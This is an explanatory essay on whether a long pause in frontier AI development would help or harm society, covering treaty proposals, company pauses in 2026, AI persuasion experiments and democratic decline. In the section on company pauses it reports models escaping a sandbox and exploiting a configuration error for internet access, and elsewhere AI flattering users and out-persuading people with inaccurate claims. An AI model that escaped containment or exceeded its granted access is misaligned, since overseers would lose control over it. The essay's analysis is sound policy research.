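# Would a long pause in frontier AI development leave society better or worse off?

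## What is a long pause in frontier AI, and what should it be compared with?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the training of their successors. In 2026 the term covers models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude. Developers train these models in stages. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, software adjusts the model's weights, which are many billions of internal numbers, until the model predicts a vast body of text well. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks, and the software strengthens behaviour that scored well. Inference is the use of the trained model. A government could forbid training during a pause and still permit inference.

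Models improve mainly through more compute and algorithmic progress. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model, often counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Algorithmic progress means better methods that reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed limit on compute restricts capability less over time. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. After ten years, that capability would need about a thousandth of the compute, so a developer could match a model that needs about 10^27 FLOP today without breaking a legal limit of 10^24 FLOP.

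Superintelligence, which nobody has built, is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Most calls for a pause come from the fear that developers will build it before they can give it trustworthy goals (the alignment problem), and that people could not regain control afterwards. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10%, though these estimates are guesses. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he gave the end of 2028 as his median estimate for when AI will do all AI research by itself.

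A long pause is a halt in frontier development, or a hard cap on frontier capabilities, that lasts at least about five years while existing systems stay in use. The restart is when development resumes, whether by decision or because the pause breaks down. Many other proposals are also called pauses. They differ in who stops, for how long, at what level of capability, and whether existing systems continue to spread, and people arguing about a pause often have different proposals in mind. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's summary of a 2023 debate, quotes one participant, David Manheim, who thought many opponents had attacked something the supporters never meant to suggest.

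### From a six-month letter to draft treaties

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter that called on all laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. More than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed it, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Everyone in the debate that Alexander summarised, held that autumn, considered AI dangerous, but the organisers could not find anyone to defend a six-month pause. Laboratories probably needed six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. Chips would keep improving during the pause, and the more careful companies would lose ground to the less careful.

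So the participants argued for other policies. Some wanted a short pause just before AI became dangerous, when researchers would have the best models to study. Others wanted to stop only until a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration could license new models. Rob Bensinger defended a total stop, which Alexander thought might delay dangerous systems by a few decades, until ordinary computers became good enough to train them. Nora Belrose opposed any pause because she expected it to lead to illegal laboratories, an exodus of the least cautious researchers, and a culture war over when to lift the ban. Manheim concluded that nearly all the participants differed in their predictions and hardly at all in their values. That seems right, and it means that evidence could in principle change their minds.

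The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, has developed the most detailed proposals for a total stop. Its research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), sets out a global moratorium, called a Halt, alongside alternatives such as a US national project. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty to implement the idea. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted.

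That ceiling is lower than the compute used to train some existing models. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so nobody could lawfully train it again, though everybody could keep using it. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at the limit to get better, potentially much better, as methods improve, so they would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. The halt would last until researchers had solved the alignment problem, potentially for decades. They say the political will for such a halt does not exist.

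The AI Futures Project published a rival plan in July 2026. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario told year by year, which the group offers as a recommendation and not as a forecast. Its centrepiece, Plan A, is a verified deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a consultant's summary that he checked against the October text, gives the sequence:

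- In 2029 the two governments strike the deal and stop all new training while inspectors fit monitoring devices in data centres. Existing models keep running.
- In 2030 research restarts in the open. Capabilities rise under a ceiling which, as Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), both countries lift at the same rate.
- In 2035 AI matches the top human experts in every field, and the governments stop it there.
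- In 2040, with alignment in much better shape, a careful climb to superintelligence begins.

Plan A has three kinds of slowdown in sequence. It starts with a halt of about a year. A capped slowdown follows, in which capabilities may rise only to an agreed ceiling that governments raise in steps. The last five years are a pause at expert level, which is just about long enough to count as a long pause. The group does not expect Plan A to happen. Hamamoto reports that the group puts the chance at between 3% and 15%, while Rodriguez and Cox give 5% to 20% for Plan A "or something like it".

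*AI 2040* also includes a shorter sketch of a full shutdown, Plan S, in which governments ban large training runs and research into better algorithms, and progress falls to a tenth of its previous speed or less. *AI 2040* is sympathetic to Plan S and says it might even be better than Plan A. It recommends Plan A mainly because it expects a shutdown deal to collapse within a decade or so, with less alignment research done by then. In the discussion beneath the AI Futures Project announcement, one participant preferred a middle course of restricting the supply of chips while letting algorithms improve, and guessed that this might gain 15 to 30 years.

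In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere also proposed a pause of perhaps ten years, built into the hardware. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, two of the co-authors, described the proposal to Nautilus.

The industry has asked for something milder than a long pause. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI research. They wanted the option of a slowdown rather than an immediate one. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*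 that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* summarises three steps that Amodei set out: outside evaluators with a permanent place inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with other governments, especially China. He favours checkpoints rather than a halt. A model that reached a defined level of capability would go no further until its developer had shown that it had particular safety properties. This is closer to a capped slowdown than to a long pause, and a developer with good enough evidence might hardly slow down.

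### The company pauses of 2026

Meanwhile companies did stop some of their own work. The main cases were these:

- In August OpenAI paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, as Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported. Training had resumed by 20 September, when OpenAI stopped it a second time.
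- In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) has the restart on 1 October. The gap was 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI used the time to set AI agents to break out of its systems, and then repaired the flaws they found.
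- On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said that no incident had caused it. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller research runs continue and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is unhappy with its progress on security by January.

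Each was a unilateral pause, in which one company, country or alliance stops while its rivals carry on. Six weeks, a little over 2% of five years, is long enough for engineers to patch a lot of software but too short to change how elections are fought or how industries are organised. The pauses of 2026 are therefore close to useless as evidence about what a long pause would do to a society.

As of early December 2026, OpenAI is training again and Anthropic is waiting until January. Amodei wants the rules written into federal law because he doubts that voluntary measures will reach every company. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, replied within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence may become. In September, Leicht and Singer noted in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026) that President Trump had indicated no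 interest and that China's foreign ministry had dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering". Singer thought Beijing might change its mind once Chinese companies saw dangerous behaviour in their own models. In November, Nautilus reported that the US and Chinese governments were still refusing to slow AI by regulation.

### Why the kind of pause matters

How long a pause can last depends largely on who takes part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both stopped, without enforcement elsewhere, they might gain a couple of years. Kokotajlo is more hopeful about the United States stopping alone, because he thinks Chinese developers largely follow American progress and would slow down too. Still, pausing frontier development worldwide for five years or more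 almost certainly requires a verified agreement, in which rival states agree to pause and each can check that the other complies.

The length of a pause matters because some effects take longer to appear than others. Ten years is long enough for several elections, for a cohort of children to go through school with the same AI tutors, and for companies and armies to settle into routines built on the systems they have. It is also long enough to build up an overhang, which is a stock of chips and methods that allows a sudden jump in capability when development restarts. Planners may also not get the length they chose. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, pointed to moratoria on genetic engineering that began as temporary and then stayed in place.

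The level of capability at which AI is paused makes an even bigger difference to daily life. Manheim found some people in 2023 who wanted to take AI back to before GPT-4. Kokotajlo thinks AI frozen at its mid-2026 level would still change society about as much as the internet did, spread over 20 years. Plan A's pause at expert-level AI involves much greater change. The share of Americans in paid work falls to 8% by 2036–37 in the version that Rodriguez and Cox describe, and to 17% by 2038 in the text Hamamoto read. The economy grows by about half in 2032 alone, which Hamamoto cites James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute as considering close to fantasy. He may well be right, but even much smaller changes would leave society in upheaval during the pause, and its politics would probably differ from those under a freeze at today's level.

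A ban on training does nothing to stop the spread of existing systems and may speed it up. In Plan S, the chips that used to train new models are switched to running existing ones, and the computing power available to users roughly doubles. A pause in frontier AI is therefore a poor way to pause AI's effects on jobs, schools or elections.

### Two futures, and three sources of change

The effect of a pause is the difference between how society fares with it and how the same society would have fared if AI development had continued. If courts weaken and voters grow angrier during a pause from 2029 to 2040, the same decline, or a worse one, might have happened without it. Suppose a country's institutions fall from 60 to 50 on an invented 100-point scale during the pause, but would have fallen to 45 without it. The country is then five points better off for having paused, even though its institutions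 got worse. Similarly, a country that improves from 60 to 65 during the pause is worse off for having paused if it would otherwise have reached 75.

Three things change a society during a pause:

- **Trends that would continue anyway (B).** Ageing populations are one example. Democratic backsliding, the gradual weakening of elections, courts, media freedom and other checks by those in power, is another.
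- **The spread of AI at its capped level (D).** People and organisations go on adopting the models they already have.
- **Effects of the pause itself (P).** These include the powers governments take to enforce it, the investment it discourages, and the quarrels over when to end it.

Without a pause the first two would happen as well, and the effects of newer, more capable models (N) would come on top. As a rough sum, ignoring the ways in which these affect one another:

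With the pause: starting point + B + D + P

Without it: starting point + B + D + N

Difference: P − N

Problems that would be equally bad with or without a pause don't affect the comparison. Evidence that democracies are in decline, or that today's chatbots are coarsening debate, is not alone an argument against a pause. It becomes one if newer models would have reversed the trend or if the pause would make it worse. Scher and colleagues apply this reasoning to the treaty they propose. They accept that it opens some routes to authoritarian rule, but argue that the current course opens more.

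Alexander's worry about a world without AI fits the same scheme. In 2023, he put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, and the chance of catastrophe or social collapse within a century, if AI never came, at more than 50%. He had in mind engineered pandemics, falling fertility and rising authoritarianism. Such risks accumulate. If a disaster has a hazard rate of 0.5%, meaning a 0.5% chance of happening each year given that it has not happened yet, the total chance over 20 years is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 9.5%. This risk counts against a pause only to the extent that advanced AI would have lowered the hazard rate. Alexander believes it would, but his figures are hunches. He also expects most of these problems to take generations to reach a crisis, so they matter much more for a hundred-year ban than for a ten-year pause.

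Most of the difficulty is in N, because nobody knows which future a pause would replace. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2040*, gives a near-full-speed race a 25% chance of avoiding a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, compared with 72% for Plan A, according to Hamamoto's summary. His co-authors' estimates for the race range from 10% to 55%. A reader who agrees with the lower estimates will accept a lot of social damage in exchange for a pause, while someone who thinks the whole range is far too pessimistic will accept very little. The fair default comparison is with whatever would most probably happen without a pause, which at the end of 2026 looks like a race with occasional company pauses of a few weeks. A capped slowdown is a harder test. Governments able to negotiate and verify a long pause could probably negotiate a capped slowdown instead, and a pause that is better than the race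 might still be worse than the slowdown.

We also need to choose when to compare the two societies. We can compare them in the same year, as in the sum. But by 2040, on the AI Futures Project's timetable, the world that never paused would have had superintelligence for about nine years, and we can sensibly say little about its newspapers or parliaments. Alternatively, we can compare the societies when each reaches superintelligence, around 2030 without a pause and around 2040 with one. Kokotajlo has this second comparison in mind in Axios' *First look*, where he argues that delay gives society more time to prepare.

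At that moment B and D no longer cancel. The society that waited has been through ten more years of every trend, good or bad, and has lived for ten more years with the AI it already had. The extra time to prepare is useful if institutions are holding steady or learning. If they are decaying, society could be less able to handle the step in 2040 than it would have been in 2030, even though the pause caused none of the decay.

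## Would public debate improve or decay during a long pause?

Public debate in many democracies was in poor shape before AI chatbots became popular, and a pause in frontier AI would leave most of the causes in place. In a 2025 survey of news audiences in 48 countries and territories by the Reuters Institute at Oxford University, 40% of people said they trusted most news most of the time, a share that had been stable for three years. The share who sometimes or often avoided the news was also 40%, up from 29% in 2017. These figures don't show whether people trust the right sources, because distrust of propaganda lowers the average as much as distrust of honest reporting does.

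Polarisation can mean disagreement over policy (issue polarisation) or dislike between the supporters of rival parties (affective polarisation). *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering* (Young, Ackland and colleagues, 2026) studied disagreement over policy in US election surveys from 1988 to 2024. It used an algorithm to split respondents into two groups of like-minded people, then measured the gap between the groups. It did not group people by party because parties can move apart without anyone changing their mind, for example if conservatives leave the Democrats and liberals leave the Republicans. The gap widened mainly between 2008 and 2020. Chatbots can't have caused that increase, because OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until the end of 2022.

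*In-Party Love, Out-Party Hate, and Affective Polarization in Twelve Established Democracies* covers 143 elections between 1961 and 2022. In most of the 12 countries, hostility towards other parties increasingly drives partisan division, more than warmth towards one's own party does.

The record for the rest of the world is patchier. *Mass Polarization across Time and Space* (Mehlhaff, 2025) uses about 3.5 million survey responses to estimate polarisation in 92 countries over 49 years. Many countries had surveys in only a few of those years, so Mehlhaff filled the gaps with a statistical model, and a smooth trend line for such a country is partly an educated guess. Young and colleagues point out that people consistently overestimate how far apart political groups are, which makes surveys that ask people how divided their country is even worse evidence. Berntzen, a co-author of a 2026 survey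 experiment in nine democracies, warns in the University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* that the United States may also be a poor guide to other places.

It's also unclear how much technology contributed to the rise in partisan dislike. Internet use, income inequality and immigration rose in most rich democracies, but no faster in those where partisan dislike grew. Cable news and growing racial divisions fit the pattern better, because they are more particular to the United States. This makes it less likely that pausing one technology would calm politics, or that the next model would wreck it.

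These trends belong under B in the earlier sum, so they count against a pause only if we compare societies at the moment each reaches superintelligence. Even then, we shouldn't simply extrapolate them, because most of the American rise came in 12 of the 36 years.

### What today's chatbots can already do

AI held at its late-2026 level would still be better than expert humans at changing minds in a text conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a partner for about 14 minutes. The partner was either a person or an AI, and participants weren't told which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated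 to politics.

The AI's human opponents included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international tournament, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After they lost, 43 of them came back for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place, but they lost again.

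| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote about 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them.

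The number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Participants hardly noticed their partner's errors. The correlation between the share of inaccurate claims and the feeling that the partner had "lied or made things up" was only 0.05. In these experiments, an advocate with a weak case could do about as well by adding more claims. Competition between persuaders would tend to leave people better informed if false claims persuaded less well than true ones.

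The effects had mostly faded when the researchers surveyed 2,782 participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to tell apart from zero. In the fourth experiment, on charitable giving, the AI raised about 15 pence more than professional canvassers out of a £1 bonus that participants could keep or give away, but about four and a half months later there was no detectable difference in what people gave.

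A lasting change of two points from a single chat is still large by the standards of political persuasion, and a campaign that reached voters in the last week before an election wouldn't need the effect to last. The hard part would be reaching them. The participants were paid volunteers who sat through a long text exchange with a stranger, and most voters would close the chat. Hackenburg and colleagues also make this point, and add that for mass persuasion the number of people reached can matter more than how persuasive each message is. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

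The same skill can also make beliefs more accurate. In a 2024 experiment that Hackenburg and colleagues cite, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had an AI argue with people about a conspiracy theory they believed in. Their belief weakened, and the effect was still present two months later. Many psychologists had supposed that such beliefs hardly respond to evidence. Costello and others have since reported that AI is also effective at talking people into conspiracy theories. So whether AI persuasion makes beliefs more or less accurate depends on who writes the AI's instructions. Accuracy also varied by model in the persuasion experiments, where some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

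Today's AI tools would keep spreading during a pause. Campaigns reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with voters, and AI writes a growing share of social media posts. Anybody can make a fake video or clone a voice with existing tools. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 7% of people, and 15% of those under 25, used a chatbot for news every week. Those shares would probably rise a great deal over a ten-year pause at the current level of AI. Chatbots also tend to flatter their users, because developers train them partly on what users approve of, and users like to hear that they're right.

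### Would people adapt if the technology stood still?

The best argument that a pause would help public debate is that people could get used to one level of AI before the next arrived. At present, even research lags behind new models. The persuasion experiments began in October 2025, and by the follow-up 11 months later, OpenAI had moved on from GPT-5.4, one of the models in the study, to GPT-6 Astra. Platform rules take longer to develop than experiments, and school curricula take even longer.

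If the models stopped changing, a finding from one year would still apply five years later, and a regulator could test, fix and retest measures based on it. Given the result about speed, for example, a messaging platform could limit how much and how fast an automated account writes, which should remove much of the AI's edge over a human campaigner. That wouldn't work everywhere, since people who ask a chatbot a question usually want a long answer quickly.

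The evidence that audiences would learn to protect themselves is weak so far. Labelling messages as AI-generated has not reduced their effect. Schools and news organisations might find something better in ten years, and some people would surely grow tired of chatbots that agree with them, but it is little more than a hope that either would protect audiences.

Models could still become more persuasive during a pause, because developers can make an existing model more persuasive with a small amount of extra training. As a rule of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOP for each model weight, per word fragment of training text. Tuning a model with a trillion weights on 20,000 recorded conversations, say 100 million fragments in total, would take about 6 × 10^20 FLOP. The treaty drafted at MIRI would leave training below 10^22 FLOP unrestricted, so this would be legal if inspectors counted only the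 new training. The UK AI Security Institute withholds most of the transcripts from its experiments partly because others could use them to train persuasive models. A pause meant to protect public debate would need specific limits on training for persuasion as well as a cap on general capability.

Even so, adapting to slow change is easier than adapting to fast change. The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that advanced AI could produce a century's worth of new ideas and discoveries in a decade. They expect this to improve people's reasoning overall, since AI would also help with checking facts and forecasting. That seems optimistic about a public that would have to absorb one upheaval after another. A well-run pause would prevent that rush of upheavals while it lasted.

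### Time to think

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill want much more than time to adapt. Both have argued for a "long reflection", in which humanity first makes itself safe from extinction and then takes a long time, perhaps centuries, to work out what it values before doing anything irreversible, which might include settling other star systems or handing control to a superintelligence. A ten-year pause would be a very short version of this, and it would start with the danger from AI still unresolved. But the same reasoning applies, because decisions that can't be undone deserve more time.

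Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed separating deliberation from competition. Today a country or movement that stops to think can lose ground to rivals that don't. It may also have to adopt whatever beliefs win supporters or wars, true or not. Christiano imagines a world where everyone has secure property and a good standard of living, so nobody loses their share of the future by taking their time. Groups could then agree not to race ahead of or manipulate one another, or they could divide into communities with their own rules.

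A verified agreement between the United States and China would achieve a small part of this, because neither government could gain by rushing to train a better model. But political parties would still compete for votes and media companies for attention, and those contests probably shape everyday debate more than the AI race does.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who designed an early form of digital money, doubts that people think better when competition eases. In an exchange with Christiano, he suggested that humanity's habits of reasoning may have got as far as they did because of competition. On his account, Enlightenment standards of argument spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest and to catch up in living standards. Remove the pressure and those standards could drift. He described two ways in which this might happen:

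- People hold beliefs partly to signal which group they belong to, as they do with clothes. Standards of argument could then change at random, as fashions do.
- New technologies disrupt old habits of debate without anyone intending it. Dai thinks cable news and social media have done this.

If he is right, a society could stay under the influence of bad ideas for generations. Dai asked Christiano how much of its potential value humanity would lose by deliberating badly. His own estimate was easily more than half.

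Christiano replied that he saw little evidence for permanent backsliding on that scale. Many of the historical cases involved violence or insecure property, which his proposal is meant to remove. He suggested that communist China might come closest to supporting Dai's view, if it changed course only because its policies failed in practice, but he didn't find much evidence for that reading. He guessed that people would lose about 10% of the future's value through mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% through mistakes that are harder to avoid. He thought competition might halve the first of these losses. He agreed that hardly anyone works on the problem, and thought it was about as important as alignment but received between a tenth and a hundredth of the investment.

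Dai accepted that he had no direct evidence of permanent backsliding, since nobody can observe the far future. As signs of how bad things had already become, he said that personal attacks were normal in local policy discussions and that people close to him were certain the 2020 US presidential election had been stolen. These are anecdotes, and someone his age in 1968 could have found equally alarming ones.

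Christiano's reading of history is more convincing. Societies that adopted destructive ideas have usually abandoned them, though often after terrible suffering. But if material failure is what ends bad policies, as the China example suggests, a wealthy society with capable AI could keep them for longer. This risk would be greater in a pause at the expert level of Plan A than in a pause at today's level, because the economy would be much richer.

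A pause can also go wrong without permanent backsliding, because even ten years of fanaticism would be long enough to ruin a restart. In another discussion, Dai imagined something like China's Cultural Revolution breaking out while humanity was deliberately delaying advanced AI. The movement in power might decide to build it at once and lock in its own values, whatever the risk. The person he was arguing with expected such episodes to pass and longer trends, like the abolition of slavery, to resume, but conceded that Dai's scenario was plausible.

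Delay gives a movement like that more chances to take power. Suppose the chance is 1% a year in the United States and 1% a year in China. Over a ten-year pause, the chance that such a movement takes power in at least one of them is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. If a race reached superintelligence in two years, the figure would be about 4%. The 1% is invented, and a race has its own dangers, which may well be greater. But this risk counts against a pause and grows with each year of it.

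### Dai's case for pausing anyway

Despite these worries, Dai supports a pause and would like it to last for decades, because he expects AI to get better at persuasion faster than at philosophy or long-range strategy.

Developers train AI most easily where they have plenty of examples and quick, cheap feedback. A computer can check a proof or run a program in moments, but people have to judge whether a philosophical argument is any good, and an AI may learn to impress them more easily than it learns to be right. Dai notes that researchers who use one model to grade another keep running into this problem. He also thinks AI could slow philosophy down in absolute terms, by producing plausible bad arguments or by convincing people that their own bad ideas are brilliant.

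The persuasion experiments give his argument some support. Persuasion is easy to score by asking people what they think before and after an AI talks to them for 15 minutes. A developer could collect thousands of such scores in a few weeks, but nobody knows how to collect reliable scores on that scale for whether an argument about what humanity ought to value is correct.

Dai also has a mathematical reason to prefer a long pause to a short one. Suppose a single philosophical problem has a 50% chance of being solved in time without a pause, 75% with ten extra years, and 87.5% with twenty. The first decade is then worth twice as much as the second. Now suppose there are four such problems, that they are independent, and that a good future requires a solution to all of them:

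| Length of pause | One problem | Four problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.5^4 ≈ 6% |
| 10 years | 75% | 0.75^4 ≈ 32% |
| 20 years | 87.5% | 0.875^4 ≈ 59% |

With four problems, the second decade adds slightly more than the first (27 percentage points against 25), so the early years don't capture most of the benefit. The calculation assumes that people keep making progress throughout the pause. Dai doubts this when he worries about drifting standards, and his two positions are consistent only if a pause comes with serious work on how people reason. He also hopes to raise human intelligence, so that each new generation would be better at these problems than the last, but that seems unlikely to help within ten years.

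One of his critics thinks he has the order wrong, and that AI might speed up philosophy more than experimental science because philosophers don't have to wait for lab results. Current systems already seem fairly good at philosophy. The critic would pause later, when AI could contribute much more, and guesses that waiting might make the pause ten times as valuable. The critic thinks a pause just after GPT-4 would have achieved almost nothing.

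Dai has since accepted that the point about laboratories is plausible. On timing, he answers that there can be more than one pause. An early one, he argues, would set up the institutions and the precedent for another, and would give developers time to make AI better at philosophy before it became even better at manipulation. The critic replied that a pause without visible results would make people less willing to try again. Both effects are possible, and which is stronger depends on whether anyone uses the first pause well.

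### Better advisers, later

The AI Futures Project's Plan A relies on the opposite expectation, that AI will improve debate. The project hopes that today's forecasting tools will grow into a wide range of AI advisers that voters, politicians and journalists use to work out what a policy would do. Alexander, summarising the plan in Astral Codex Ten, admits that genius-level AI doesn't by itself give anybody the political will to solve problems. Under the plan, that political will is supposed to come from the advisers showing convincingly that good policies would work and that the alternatives would be much worse.

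If that hope is sound, a freeze at today's level would hold back better AI advisers along with better AI persuaders, and people would face the difficult politics of a pause with only the help today's models can give. In the terms of the sum, the pause would give up this benefit of newer models (N). People could still build a good deal on existing models, including forecasting services and tools that check a politician's claims during a speech, so the loss is the difference between those tools and what newer models would have made possible.

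An adviser that convinces people of the truth looks much like one that convinces them of something false, and participants in the experiments could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Dai asks what happens if political leaders can't trust the answers they get, or shouldn't. He also points out that AI systems could give different people quite different answers. If each party had its own adviser, voters might end up further apart than they are now, with each side citing more evidence.

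If an AI adviser had a public record of forecasting more accurately than its rivals, people would have a reason to believe it that doesn't depend on how well it argues. But a forecast about the effect of a tax reform over five years can't be checked for five years, and if developers replace the model every few months, nobody will still be using it by then. During a long pause, the same adviser could stay in service long enough to earn a reputation, good or bad.

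That gives an early pause one advantage over Plan A's timetable, on which advisers would improve every year until 2035. Whether that advantage makes up for having weaker advisers depends mostly on whether people would consult the record. Plan A's stronger advisers would probably do more for public debate than a freeze at the 2026 level if governments and news organisations scored advisers openly and dropped the bad ones. But if people chose whichever adviser agreed with them, stronger advisers would do more damage, and the early freeze would be safer.

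## Would democratic institutions be stronger or weaker when development resumed?

Whoever governs when development resumes will decide how fast capabilities rise, which companies may train new models, whose orders those models obey and who may inspect them. Courts, a legislature and voters would put pressure on these decisions if the government still answered to them. If it had escaped those checks, it could decide for its own benefit, and the AI it then controlled might make it very hard to remove. To judge how a pause affects democracy, we should therefore compare a society that pauses with one that doesn't when each reaches superintelligence, not in the same year.

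### Twenty years of decline

The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg and Freedom House, an American nonprofit, publish the best-known yearly measures of democracy. V-Dem asks more than 4,200 scholars and other experts detailed questions about the countries they know, and combines the answers with a statistical model. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and covers elections, the freedoms they depend on, and the limits that courts, legislatures and the law place on the executive. Freedom House gives each country 0 to 4 points on each of 25 indicators, for a maximum of 100, and rates it Free, Partly Free or Not Free.

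V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman et al., 2026) counts 44 countries that are becoming less democratic and 18 that are becoming more so, compared with 12 and 27 in 2005. A country joins one of these lists when small yearly changes in its electoral score add up to more than 0.1. The number in decline has fallen from a peak of 50 in 2021, but Nord and colleagues are wary of treating this as good news, because some countries, such as Russia and Türkiye, left the list after their rulers had finished dismantling democracy. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) reports that scores fell in 54 countries and rose in 35 during 2025, the 20th consecutive year in which declines outnumbered gains.

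The size of the decline depends on how countries are weighted. The average country's score has fallen by 10% since 2012, back to its 1995 level. When countries are weighted by population, the average has fallen by 30% since 2003, back to its 1978 level. India accounts for much of the difference.

A handful of governments control frontier AI, so neither average matters much for a restart. Freedom House scores China 9 out of 100, the same as the year before. The United States' V-Dem score, by contrast, fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, and in 2025 alone the country dropped from 20th place to 51st out of 179. The biggest change was in the score for Congress's willingness to restrain the president, which fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in a year. Since 2000, only six countries have had a larger one-year fall in the overall index, and all six had coups, counting the Tunisian president's coup against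 his own country's institutions.

The scores for American elections remained stable, but V-Dem reassesses most of them only in election years, so those still describe 2024. Neither report covers Hungary's election of April 2026 or the US midterms in November.

### Can we trust the experts?

Both indices rest on expert judgement. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that this could be a serious problem. They looked at facts that need less interpretation, such as how often ruling parties lose elections and whether leaders evade term limits, and found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade. One explanation they offered is that experts had become gloomier or stricter as news coverage of backsliding increased.

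Carl Henrik Knutsen and colleagues, most of them connected with V-Dem, replied that simple facts don't capture how modern leaders weaken democracy. A president who controls the main television channels can still hold elections that look normal. They also tested whether V-Dem's experts had become harsher over time and found little evidence of it. Their first point is persuasive, but the second is harder to settle because we have no independent record of how democratic countries really are.

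V-Dem and Freedom House also disagree. V-Dem cut the American score by 24% in 2025, while Freedom House lowered its score by 3 points to 81 and still rates the country Free. Democracy Without Borders, a campaign group, reports that Freedom House counts 106 electoral democracies, unchanged from a year earlier. V-Dem counts 87 democracies of any kind, with a margin of error from 74 to 95, so even its upper bound is below Freedom House's count.

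It seems fairly safe to say that democracy is declining. Nine African countries have had coups since 2019, and El Salvador abolished presidential term limits in 2025. This evidence doesn't rest on expert judgments that pessimism could skew. The size of the decline and its speed in the United States are much less certain.

Freedom House attributes the 20-year decline mainly to coups, wars, elected leaders who attack institutions, and harsher repression by governments that were already authoritarian. As with polarisation, most of the decline came before chatbots, and a pause wouldn't stop it.

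### How often do countries recover?

Democratic decline is much less worrying if it usually reverses. *When Autocratization Is Reversed* (Nord et al., 2025) finds that 52% of all episodes of decline since 1900 turned into recoveries within a few years, as did 73% of those in the last 30 years. About nine in ten recoveries returned the country to its earlier level of democracy or above it, though for some countries that level was low.

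Matías Bianchi, Nic Cheeseman and Jennifer Cyr were much more pessimistic the same year in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*. They asked whether recoveries last, and found that most of the recent ones they examined had faded within about five years. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a country can recover fully and then relapse. We need to know how likely a country is to be democratic in the year development resumes, so relapses matter as much as recoveries.

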